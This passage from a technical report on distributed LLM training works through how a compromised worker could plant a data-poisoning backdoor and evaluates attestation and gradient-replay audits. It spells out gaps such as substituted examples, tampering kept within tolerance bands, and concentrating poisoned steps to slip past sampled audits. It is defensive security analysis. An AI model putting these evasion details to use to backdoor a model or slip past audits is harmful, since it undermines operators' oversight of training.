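None of these studies put all the poison in one worker's shard. What follows is arithmetic based on their results and not an experiment.

If 1,000 workers split a run of 260 billion tokens equally, each processes 260 million. One worker could then insert all 250 poisoned documents, which total 420,000 tokens, by replacing only 0.16% of its assigned text. With N equal workers, poison that makes up a fraction ε of the whole dataset would take up N · ε of one worker's shard. Poisoning 0.1% of the dataset in a run with 1,000 workers would therefore take up the entire shard.

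| Amount of poison | Share of the whole run | Share of one shard in 1,000 | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | 0.00016% | 0.16% | Gibberish backdoor worked in the 13-billion-parameter model, before post-training |
| 2,500 documents (Hu and colleagues) | 0.0005% | 0.5% | 1.4% of prompts, at least one hit in 32, one run |
| Lowest rate for gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.001% | 1% | Measurable effect after post-training |
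| 50,000 documents (Hu and colleagues) | 0.01% | 10% | 0.8% of prompts, at least one hit in 32, one run |
| About 500,000 documents (Hu and colleagues) | 0.1% | 100% | 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts, at least one hit in 32, depending on the trigger |

If more than 1,000 workers share the training data equally, each holds less than 0.1% of it, so a single worker cannot poison 0.1% of the corpus. With 12,288 workers, that much poison would fill about 12 shards. A single worker is therefore a plausible source of a backdoor that needs a few hundred documents, but not of one that needs 0.1% of the corpus.

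The answer is different for fine-tuning because the datasets are much smaller. If a dataset of 100,000 examples were divided among 100 workers, the 90 poisoned examples at the upper end of the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo would make up 9% of one worker's shard.

The counts include only documents that the model trains on. Published text may be lost during web crawling or data curation, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much survives. A compromised worker that swaps its examples after the data has been prepared avoids this loss.

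Souly et al. and Hu et al. both scattered their poison at random. In a run with 1,000 workers, 250 documents placed at random would end up with about 220 different workers. Under a plain average, putting all 250 in one worker's shard should produce the same model if they fall in the same steps, because the average does not depend on which worker processed which example. This follows from how data parallelism works, but there seems to be no published test of it.

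The equivalence fails if the training procedure treats workers individually. A rule that discards outlying gradients might remove the gradient from one heavily poisoned shard but miss the same documents when many workers each hold one or two. In federated learning, a concentrated shard could also pull one participant's copy of the model far from the others before the server averages them. The pretraining experiments did not test either case. Hu and colleagues, for instance, used only 8 to 16 data-parallel workers, averaged their gradients normally and did not control which workers received the poisoned documents.

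It is also unclear how much timing matters. An attacker who controls a worker for one week of a long run can insert poison only during that week. The fine-tuning results suggest that early poison may fade and that late poison may have little effect once the learning rate is low, but in the Pythia tests the stage of pretraining made little difference when the learning rate was the same. Neither experiment followed a short burst of poison through a full, large pretraining run and realistic post-training.

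Batch size may also matter. Pythia's batches held about 2 million tokens, while DeepSeek-V4's largest held 94.4 million. In a batch that large, a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens makes up less than 0.002% of the tokens averaged into the gradient. Adam's scaling might offset some of this dilution, but no one has shown that 250 documents would still be enough. DeepSeek's run also used 33 trillion tokens, about 127 times as many as the largest run of Souly and colleagues. If 250 documents were enough at that scale, they would make up 0.0013% of the shard of one worker among 1,000. If the backdoor instead needed 0.1% of all the training data, that worker would have to replace all 33 billion tokens in its shard.

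## What hardware attestation proves about a training worker

An operator who keeps no record of each worker's gradient can instead require each machine to prove, through hardware attestation, which software it is running before it joins the run. Attestation is strong evidence about the program that computes a gradient, but by itself it provides no evidence about the examples the program uses.

### From measurement to admission

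*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in attestation. The attester is the machine being checked, the verifier judges its evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that a sound machine should produce. In a training run, the worker is the attester and the operator is the relying party. One organization can fill several roles, so the operator could also run the verifier.

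The procedure has four steps:

1. Measurement: code in read-only memory computes a hash of the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can then measure the training program.
2. Signing: the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. A protected part of the hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a private key that other software on the machine cannot read.
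3. Comparison: the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the reference values.
4. Admission: if everything matches, the operator lets the worker join the run or sends it a key to decrypt its data.

Many systems combine successive measurements in one register by computing

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, m is the hash of the next component and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. Changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final value.

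If someone with administrator access edits one line of the training program so that the worker sends a false gradient, the program's hash changes, the comparison fails, and the operator withholds the key. The attacker would instead have to interfere in a way that does not change the measurement.

A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that the machine belongs in the run. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, a cluster operator needs a list of its own machines.

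### What a GPU worker's report contains

A GPU cannot provide a complete trusted execution environment alone. It depends on a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU isolates from the host computer (Intel, 2026). A full check therefore combines evidence from the CPU with evidence from each GPU. Intel's attestation service verifies the CPU's evidence and normally forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA, and one request can cover up to eight GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds.

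NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the attestation result for a GPU. They cover the hardware model, the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU), and whether the driver and VBIOS measurements match the reference values. Other fields cover the certificates, the nonce, secure boot and whether debugging is off. No field describes the training program, the model's weights, the data or the gradient. NVIDIA summarizes the result as proof that the GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

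Evidence about the training program has to come from the CPU side. Intel's sample report contains one measurement of the virtual machine as first built and four registers for software that loads later. The digits shown for the fourth register, which is available for measuring applications, are all zeros. A report like this could pass even if nobody had measured the training program separately. The operator therefore has to include the program in the measured virtual machine or have it measured as it loads.

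The operator also has to supply the expected value for that program, because no manufacturer can publish the correct hash of a laboratory's private training code. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its own components, and the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows entries for GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches.

A genuine report can also describe a machine with known weaknesses. In Intel's sample, both GPUs pass, but the report marks the CPU platform as out of date and lists six security advisories. The operator sets the policy on whether such a machine may join.

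### Attested code with ordinary storage

In the simplest design, the operator attests the training program, and the worker reads its shard from ordinary storage. Attestation protects most directly against false gradients, because a worker has to depart from the declared code to send one, and the hardware measures that code. As long as the approved program stays intact, it computes G(θ, B), the correct gradient for whatever examples B it receives, and an attacker can't make it send an arbitrary vector or multiply its gradient by a thousand.

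But the attacker can still choose B. Someone with write access to storage could replace part of the shard, and the approved program would compute the correct gradient for the replacement text. The attestation report would be the same as for an honest worker because neither the hardware nor the program has changed.

Attesting the code removes the extra power an attacker gains from sending false gradients. It still leaves a serious gap for backdoors, because poisoned training examples alone can be enough to plant one.

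### Attested code that checks its data

The second design adds a data check to the measured program. The program hashes each example before using it and rejects any whose hash doesn't match the data manifest.

The check and the training both have to happen inside the trusted environment. Otherwise, malware on the host could change the example after the check. A program can prevent this by copying the example into protected memory, then checking and training on that same copy.

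The program must also be able to recognize the right manifest. If it accepted any manifest in storage, an attacker could replace the examples and the manifest together. The operator could build the manifest's hash, or the key that verifies its signature, into the measured program, or the worker could include the manifest's hash in its report. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) notes that attestation evidence typically contains additional data about the execution, along with the hash of the code and the signature.

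The manifest should specify which examples belong to each step as well as which belong to the dataset. Otherwise a worker could repeat some approved examples and omit others, and every individual hash would still match.

Encrypting a worker's data shard does not by itself prevent other data from being substituted for it. Birkholz and colleagues describe services that release the key to confidential data only after a machine passes attestation. Releasing the key shows that an approved program can read the data, but the same program might also accept unencrypted text from another source. To prevent substitution, the program has to reject everything except the declared data.

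Even a perfect check against the manifest does nothing about upstream poisoning, because the poisoned document's hash is on the list.

### Protecting the gradient exchange

In both of these designs, the correct gradient leaves the trusted environment on its way to the other workers. Someone who controls the host computer or the network could then alter it before it is averaged. This is still gradient tampering, even though the worker computed the gradient correctly.

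The third design also protects this exchange. Each approved program can create a cryptographic key pair inside its environment, keep the private key there and include the public key in its attestation report. Intel's sample report contains a public key supplied this way. Other workers can use a program's public key to set up a protected connection and reject messages that do not come from the attested program.

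Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the cryptography needed for traffic between a CPU and a GPU. The sender encrypts each message and attaches an authentication tag, and the receiver recomputes the tag. If anyone has changed the message, the tags differ and decryption fails. Both sides also keep a counter, so an old message is invalid if someone resends it.

Combining gradients is harder to protect than sending a message between two points. During an all-reduce, machines may add their own gradients to partial sums and pass the results on. An authentication tag protects a partial sum in transit, but it can't reveal that the sender added the wrong number. Every machine that takes part in the addition therefore needs attestation, including any network switches that do some of the adding.

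Protection also has to cover the links between GPUs. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the confidential mode for eight GPUs does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between them. NVIDIA attributes this to performance. Attestation in that mode does measure the switches as well as the GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the later Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it is the first rack-scale platform to do so.

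The 12,288 GPUs in Fan and colleagues' largest run would fill 1,536 eight-GPU servers or 171 of the new racks, so gradients would still have to cross between separately protected units. In the abstract of a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) say it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. Among the problems NVIDIA has encountered, they also list binding separate components together so that nobody can relay or substitute evidence. In a relay attack, a compromised machine passes off a sound machine's evidence as its own.

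The table compares the three designs, assuming that the hardware is secure, the approved program has no exploitable flaws and every participant has passed attestation.

| What the operator protects | Gradient tampering | Substitution of examples | Upstream poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Stops it inside the worker, but not after the gradient leaves | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Code and declared data | Stops it inside the worker, but not after the gradient leaves | Stops it | Does not stop it |
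| Code, declared data and gradient exchange | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it |

### Recording what the program does

Ordinary attestation measures a program when it loads. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that also records what the program does during training. The system, called Sentinel, is unrelated to the SENTINEL detector of Dolatabadi and colleagues. It is designed for federated learning, where differences between honest participants' data make malicious updates hard to spot.

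The developers add monitoring instructions to the training program. While it runs, a recorder inside a trusted execution environment logs the program's control flow (the path it takes through its functions and branches) and its use of critical variables, such as the data, weights, gradients and loss. At the end of each round, the recorder signs these records together with the model update and a fresh nonce from the server.

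The server compares the recorded path with the expected one and checks that each variable changed legitimately. For example, gradients must come from the normal backward pass, and only the optimizer may change the weights. The server excludes any update that fails a check.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues simulated 100 participants training small image classifiers. One attack diverted the program to a malicious optimizer, and another replaced the honest update with a harmful one. The backdoor versions of these attacks had success rates of 8% to 71% with plain averaging, at least 97% with Krum, and 0% in every test with Sentinel. The result for Krum is unsurprising because the attacks were designed to defeat it.

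In tests on Raspberry Pi computers, recording increased training time by 8.7% to 20.0% and memory use by less than 1%. The server needed about 2 to 6 milliseconds to verify each report. This overhead is modest, but the tests used small models with a simple and predictable sequence of operations. They don't establish how much overhead there would be in recording every relevant operation on thousands of GPUs.

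Sentinel mitigates data poisoning, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues say, but only after the program has loaded the dataset. It then makes the dataset read-only, so an attacker can't change the examples in memory. It has no independent list of what the participant should have loaded, so someone who poisons the file beforehand would produce a valid record of honest training on poisoned data. The "data-only" attacks in the paper's experiments altered the program's variables and did not test this case.

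### A trusted CPU with an untrusted GPU

Many existing GPUs have no trusted execution environment, so *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines an untrusted GPU with a trusted environment on the CPU to verify differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a model reveals about any one training record by capping each example's influence and adding random noise to the gradients. A company might secretly leave out the noise because it makes the model less accurate.

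In this design, the trusted CPU environment holds the official weights, runs the optimizer and adds the noise. The GPU computes the gradient and sends it to the CPU. At every step, the CPU checks that the gradient's length is within the permitted limit. At randomly chosen steps, it also recomputes the gradient from its own weights and the same batch and compares the two.

If the CPU checks each step with probability p, and M steps contain errors large enough to fail a check, the chance of catching at least one is

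1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 0.05, for instance, the CPU would catch at least one of 50 such steps about 92% of the time, but a lone step only 5% of the time.

CPUs and GPUs also round numbers differently, so even honest results differ slightly, and Ge and colleagues had to allow small discrepancies. To prevent an attacker from accumulating many small errors, the CPU keeps a running total of the discrepancies from ordinary checks and stops training if the total becomes too large. It repeats doubtful calculations at higher precision.

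On language model tasks, the whole system took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary GPU training with differential privacy. Training entirely inside the CPU's trusted environment was about eight to nine times slower than on the GPU. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-medium and RoBERTa-large, which have a few hundred million parameters each, with a technique that updates only a small set of added weights. Pretraining a very large model would require the CPU to hold and update far more weights, so these percentages may not apply.

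The design allows some false gradients through. Ge and colleagues set the threshold at 50 false steps, or 0.33% to 0.89% of the language model training, because their simulated attackers gained little accuracy with that many. They warn that other attacks could behave differently. A backdoor attacker has a goal other than accuracy, so these results don't show that 50 false steps are harmless.

### What a valid report cannot rule out

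An attestation report describes a machine at one moment, while a training run can last for weeks. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence. In Intel's sample, the result expires after five minutes, but repeating attestation only partly solves this problem. A nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements may still date from when the machine started. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running program without changing any measured file, the next report could contain the same hashes.

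The approved program may also have been unsafe from the start. A hash identifies one version of the code, including any bugs. If an insider adds malicious code before the operator records the expected hash, the malicious version becomes the approved one.

A training program, with its libraries, drivers and communication software, is a large amount of code to trust, which makes this problem worse. Takagi and Hasegawa observe that complex programs inside trusted environments are more prone to bugs, and that researchers have found vulnerabilities in some systems built to keep saved state consistent.

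Saved state is a particular concern because large runs often restart after hardware failures. A trusted environment normally loses its memory when it stops, so it has to save an encrypted copy outside. Takagi and Hasegawa explain that an attacker may be able to give it an older copy, which is a rollback attack, or run several instances from the same saved state. In training, a worker restored from an old copy could compute a correct gradient for outdated weights or process a batch it had already used. The operator therefore has to check not only the program but also that the weights and the position in the data are current.

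Attestation also doesn't detect silent data corruption, because the program's measurement is correct even when a faulty chip miscalculates the gradient.

Attestation depends on keeping the signing key secret, because anyone who obtained it could sign false evidence for any program. Researchers have published physical attacks that weaken some trusted hardware, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A laboratory can limit physical access to its own cluster, but in an open training run over the internet, strangers own the machines. The run therefore has more reason to require attestation, but the owners also have the physical access that these attacks need.

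## Checking a worker's gradients by recomputing them

An operator can check a worker's gradients by recomputing them on another machine that the operator trusts, even if the worker has no trusted execution environment. The operator takes the weights the worker started from, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with what the worker reported.

Repeating every step would roughly double the computation needed for training, so most published systems repeat only a sample. Their designers usually had in mind a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and wants evidence that the company followed instructions. These systems therefore audit a trainer who controls every machine, rather than one corrupted worker in an otherwise honest cluster.

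### Fixing the record before choosing what to check

A sample is useful only if the trainer cannot tell in advance which steps the auditor will open. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe a typical sequence for outsourced fine-tuning:

1. Commitment: before training, the customer and the trainer fix the starting weights, the settings and a hash of the dataset.
2. Recording: at every step, the trainer records hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after it. Every few steps, it also saves a full checkpoint.
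3. Sealing: when training ends, the trainer hands over a hash that covers the whole record, so it can't change any entry afterwards.
4. Selection: only then does the auditor draw the steps to check, using random numbers that nobody could have known earlier.
5. Replay: the auditor loads the last checkpoint before each chosen step, repeats the training from there and compares the results with the record.

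If the run saves a checkpoint every five steps, checking step 38 means loading the state saved after step 35 and repeating steps 36, 37 and 38. Besides the weights, the checkpoint has to contain the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data, because each of them can affect the next step.

To catch a falsified step, the auditor has to replay a stretch of training that includes it, because later steps will not look wrong. If a trainer falsifies step 38 and then trains honestly, step 39 is a correct computation from the falsified weights.

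Xia, Xu and Wang tried this on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model, in which they had planted two false reports and one skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the trainer had reported a false size for the update. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because reaching a chosen step usually meant repeating several others. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

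### From proof of learning to proof of training data

This approach began as a way to settle who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that trainers keep a log as evidence of their work. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes the log as containing checkpoints, the data points used and the settings for each update. A verifier can repeat any step and measure how far the result is from the logged checkpoint. Someone who had stolen only the finished weights would have to invent a training history that produced them, and Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards through gradient descent takes at least as much effort as training.

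Other researchers soon forged records that passed this test. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) described the weakness as still unfixed. Proof of effort also doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, because a malicious trainer may have done all the work and lied only about the data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed that kind of lie in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their definition, a trainer has used the dataset D* to produce the weights W*, but may claim to have used a different dataset D. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the claimed data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. A valid Proof-of-Training-Data protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

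P(accept an honest transcript) ≥ 1 − δ₁

P(reject a false transcript with D ≠ D*) ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both error rates, δ₁ and δ₂, must be well below one half. The second condition has to hold against any attacker with a feasible amount of computing power, whereas Proof-of-Learning only had to stop attackers who used less computing power than honest training requires. Choi and colleagues do not claim to have met this standard, but offer a set of tests as a starting point.

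One of their measures prevents a trainer from designing examples around the model's current weights, so that an apparently legitimate step moves the model wherever the trainer wants. They derive a seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the examples and ∘ means joining values end to end. The trainer chooses the random number s_rand, which allows several different runs on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, and any change to the data changes the seed. The trainer therefore cannot know, when choosing an example, what the weights will be when the model trains on it. This gives little protection against an ordinary backdoor example, which pushes the model toward the attacker's goal at almost any weights.

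Another test uses the fact that a model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than comparable text it has not seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier computes

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. Invented checkpoints do not show the jump. Choi and colleagues needed only 1% of the examples for this test. Together, this test and the check of the data order took about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, not counting any retraining of suspicious segments.

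The memorization test cannot detect undeclared additions, because the verifier does not know which examples to try. In a run with a 124-million-parameter model, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of text from another source to one of 18 segments. The test did not detect the added text, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the discrepancy.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a check that takes much less compute than training is "near certain" to fail if the datasets differ in only a few data points, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. This limitation became much more serious once Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) make the same connection in *OPEN-1B*. Each segment in the 2023 experiment held about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition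 came to about 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer.

### How far apart two honest results can be

Replay is complicated by the fact that honest machines don't always agree to the last digit, because the order in which a machine adds numbers affects how it rounds them. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

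Chips add numbers in parallel and in different orders, so two honest workers can get slightly different gradients from the same examples. Xia, Xu and Wang compared a GPU with a CPU on large matrix multiplications in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, and found that 0.04% to 0.2% of the results differed. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a few training steps run from the same state on the same batches are reproducible apart from such noise, which is why verifiers replay short stretches of training.

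Most schemes therefore accept any result within a tolerance. Choi and colleagues use a measure from earlier work on Proof-of-Learning, which divides the gap between the replayed weights Ŵ and the reported weights W by the average distance the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½( ‖Ŵ_i − W_(i−1)‖ + ‖W_i − W_(i−1)‖ )

If both versions moved 10 units from the starting point and ended 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* points out that a single number like this has a weakness, because many different sets of weights are the same distance from the replayed ones. A deliberate change to a few weights can produce the same error as harmless noise spread over all of them.

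Low-precision arithmetic widens the tolerance further. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked a model's internal signals while it answered requests. In bfloat16, honest rounding errors were often about as large as malicious changes that altered the output, so no threshold could separate them. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were three to four orders of magnitude smaller, which left a clear margin. In the paper's checks of training, however, rounding errors in the weights stayed small even in bfloat16.

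### Tolerance bands for gradients

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, replaced the single distance with a band that describes how honest gradient differences are distributed. They calibrated the band by repeating a short honest training run on several kinds of GPU and recording the largest difference for each entry of the gradient. They then took a series of percentiles of these differences and multiplied each by three as a safety margin.

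To audit an interval of training, a verifier replays it from its committed starting state. It then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the weights it reached and one at the weights the trainer reported. The verifier rejects the interval if the differences between the two gradients exceed the band at any percentile. A concentrated change that barely affects the total distance can still show up at the highest percentiles.

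Su and colleagues tested four kinds of cheating on models for language, images and image generation:

- leaving out one tenth of a batch
- reusing a gradient from an earlier step
- computing at lower precision than declared
- slightly altering the input, for example by changing one token

The band rejected every altered interval and no honest one. When each interval was a single step, the differences exceeded the band by an average factor of at least 700.

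In a harder test, the attacker knew the band and stayed within it. At each step, the attacker added a gradient that pushed the model towards a chosen wrong prediction, scaled as large as the band allowed. In all 100 test cases, the model's top two predictions were nearly tied, so its prediction was easy to change. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the attack changed 86 of the 100 predictions without any check and none with the band.

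Su and colleagues also ran the attack against older checks. A Proof-of-Learning-style limit on the total distance between weights stopped every attack on Qwen3-4B when each interval was one step long, but none when each was 2,000 steps long. Their simplified version of the 2023 memorization test let the attack through at full strength. None of these experiments planted a backdoor with a trigger, so they are indirect evidence about such backdoors.

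Honest trainers can also fail an audit. Su and colleagues calibrated the band on 100 steps and tested it on the next 3,000. Without the safety margin, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of those 3,000 steps. With the margin, the rate reached 1.1% in the worst case, when they used a band from one dataset on another. Even a low rate can make a false alarm likely over a long audit. If 0.1% of honest intervals fail, an audit of 1,000 intervals has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

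The whole system added an estimated 14.3% overhead to unverified training. This estimate is from a model of a fine-tuning run that changes only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. It assumes that five verifiers check a random 5% of the run in intervals of 2,000 steps, and it excludes calibration. Long intervals greatly reduce storage. Keeping the evidence for every step would take about 91 terabytes, compared with 46 gigabytes at intervals of 2,000 steps.

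Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored state. That omission is significant for optimizers such as Adam, because someone who altered the running averages could move the weights without falsifying a gradient. *ReplayAudit* compares the averages as well as the weights, and it rejected a test record in which Xia, Xu and Wang had altered the averages.

### Making replay exact

If replay reproduces every bit, the verifier doesn't need to tolerate small differences, and any difference is evidence of an error or a lie. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer uses higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results and shares the rounding decisions with the verifier. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models with 23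 million and 117 million parameters. Su and colleagues estimate that it has 4.75 times the verification overhead of their own method and needs about 1,150 times as much stored evidence.

*ReplayAudit* needs no rounding record but requires the auditor to have matching hardware and software. Both sides use settings that always add numbers in the same order. Xia, Xu and Wang replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched bit for bit. The system made each training step 13% to 50% slower for a 7-billion-parameter model, with the largest slowdown for the longest texts. Almost all of the slowdown came from the fixed order of calculation, and recording the hashes added less than 1%.

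OPEN-1B is the closest example to the distributed runs discussed here. Donaghy and colleagues trained this 1.6-billion-parameter language model from scratch on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs. They fixed the order of every addition, inside each chip and between machines, so that NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs all give identical results. They also defined one sequence of examples for the whole run before dividing it among the workers, so changing the number of machines does not change the data.

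To replay a step, an auditor's single device computes each original GPU's gradient in turn and adds the gradients in the order the cluster used. Replaying the whole run on one machine would be infeasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to check individual steps. Training that can be replayed this exactly ran about five times slower than with standard software on the same hardware. Donaghy and colleagues expect further engineering to reduce the slowdown somewhat, but a laboratory is unlikely to accept anything close to it for its largest models.

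### Replaying only the last layers

Another way to save computation is to check every step but repeat only part of it. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues propose such a method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, in *Pots* (2025). After each step, the auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, freezes the early layers and repeats the update for the last layer, which turns the model's internal signals into predictions of the next token. The backward calculation of the gradient begins at this layer, so the auditor can skip most of it. The auditor rejects the step if its updated layer differs from the trainer's by more than honest runs normally differ from each other.

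Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In one attack, the trigger made the model refuse ordinary requests, and in the other it made the model comply with harmful ones. The trainer claimed to have used clean batches, but at least 10% of each altered batch was poisoned.

At 10%, the lowest level tested, the last layer alone showed a marked difference in three of the four models. In the fourth, a Llama model, the last layer showed a marked difference only at 50%, though checking a few more layers made detection easier. A trainer could do real damage at the 10% level, where the refusal backdoor worked on 16% to 56% of triggered requests, depending on the model. Secret extra training steps were easier to detect than poison within a declared step.

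The check was up to three times faster than a training step. Checking every step would therefore still add at least a third to the computation, but it lets the auditor stop an attack at the step where it begins. The method requires identical hardware. It also becomes less accurate when one check covers several steps, because the frozen early layers no longer match the trainer's.

### How many steps to replay

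As with the random checks of Ge and colleagues, the chance of catching an attack depends mainly on how many steps the attacker altered. Suppose a run has N steps, k of them altered, and the auditor replays s steps chosen at random. If the auditor recognizes every altered step it opens, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s) ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and p = s/N is the share of steps replayed. Xia, Xu and Wang checked the formula in simulations with 200 steps, 10 of them sampled. It predicts detection rates of 5%, 23% and 41% for one, five and ten altered steps, and the simulated rates were within two percentage points of these.

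| Altered steps | 1% of steps replayed | 5% replayed | 20% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a worker inserted one poisoned document in each of 250 steps, an audit of 1% of steps would catch it about 92% of the time. A worker that altered only ten steps would escape detection nine times out of ten. To catch that worker with 90% probability, the auditor would have to replay about 21% of the run.

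A strict cap on gradient size makes a tampering worker easier to catch, because the worker may have to tamper on many steps to have much effect. If it needed 1,000 steps, auditing 1% of all steps would almost certainly catch it.

Jin and colleagues advise auditors to assume that an attacker will concentrate its changes in as few places as possible. There may be a limit to how far an attacker can concentrate a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but nobody has established that number. In a fine-tuning example from Jin and colleagues, 1,401 poisoned examples affect at least 22 blocks of four steps, so checking a random 10% of the blocks that receive training data would catch the attack about 90% of the time.

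Replaying 1% of the steps can take much more than 1% of the training compute. To repeat a step, the auditor needs the weights from just before it. Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so reaching a random step takes about 50 steps of replay on average. The auditor can avoid the extra replay by checking whole intervals between checkpoints, as OVIG does. The k in the formula is then the number of altered intervals. If all 250 altered steps fall in one interval, an audit of 1% of the intervals has a 1% chance of finding them.

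*ReplayAudit* favors steps with unusual changes in the loss or unusually large or small updates, instead of choosing steps purely at random. In one comparison, Xia, Xu and Wang set each method's sample size to give at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered step. For steps with a secretly raised learning rate, the targeted audits took 49% and 67% less time than random ones. For skipped updates, which did not stand out, the targeted audit took 38% longer. The trainer reports these signals itself and could disguise them. When the researchers smoothed the reported values at the altered steps, random sampling worked better. Their real training runs did not include poisoned data.

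Sampling also delays detection. If an operator checks a random 1% of steps as training proceeds, about 100 altered steps will occur, on average, before the operator checks one. The operator then has to find the earliest altered step and resume training from a checkpoint saved before that step.

### Whether replay would recognize one poisoned document

The 92% figure holds only if the auditor recognizes every altered step it opens. That is a reasonable assumption if replay is exact, because a single differing bit is enough to reveal the change. It is much less certain if replay allows a tolerance. Seddik and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of each altered batch, and Su and colleagues left out 10% in one of their tests, whereas one worker in a thousand supplies only 0.1% of a batch.

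The attack that stayed within OVIG's band gives a rough idea of how sensitive such a check could be. When each step had its own check, the attacker could add the malicious gradient at only about a millionth of its full strength. A poisoned text that makes up a thousandth of the batch enters the average at a thousandth of its full strength, about a thousand times that limit, so the check should detect it.

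But those tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and large runs commonly use lower precision. If lower precision made the noise roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, as it did when Jin and colleagues checked a model's answers, the band could become wide enough to hide the poisoned text. This reasoning combines results from very different experiments, so it shows only that the 92% figure is unproven for a single worker.

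Checking a worker's own gradient instead of the average would avoid the dilution. If a worker processes one sequence per step, as each GPU did in Fan and colleagues' largest run, a substituted document changes that worker's entire gradient. A mismatch would also identify the worker, whereas a mismatch in the merged weights only shows that something in the step was wrong.

An ordinary all-reduce leaves no record of what each worker sent, so the operator has to keep one to compare with the recomputed gradient. A short hash of each worker's gradient is enough if replay is exact. If the comparison allows a tolerance, the operator needs the gradient itself, because two nearly identical gradients have completely different hashes. Each gradient takes up several gigabytes for a model with billions of parameters.

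### Poison in the declared data

Replaying a worker's computation exposes both false gradients and substituted examples, since neither matches the declared computation. If the auditor uses a different chip, replay can also reveal a fault in the worker's chip, which attestation cannot.

Poison in the declared data produces no mismatch, because the auditor trains on the same poisoned data. Xia, Xu and Wang included this case in their simulations as a control, and the detection rate was 0% however much data they poisoned.

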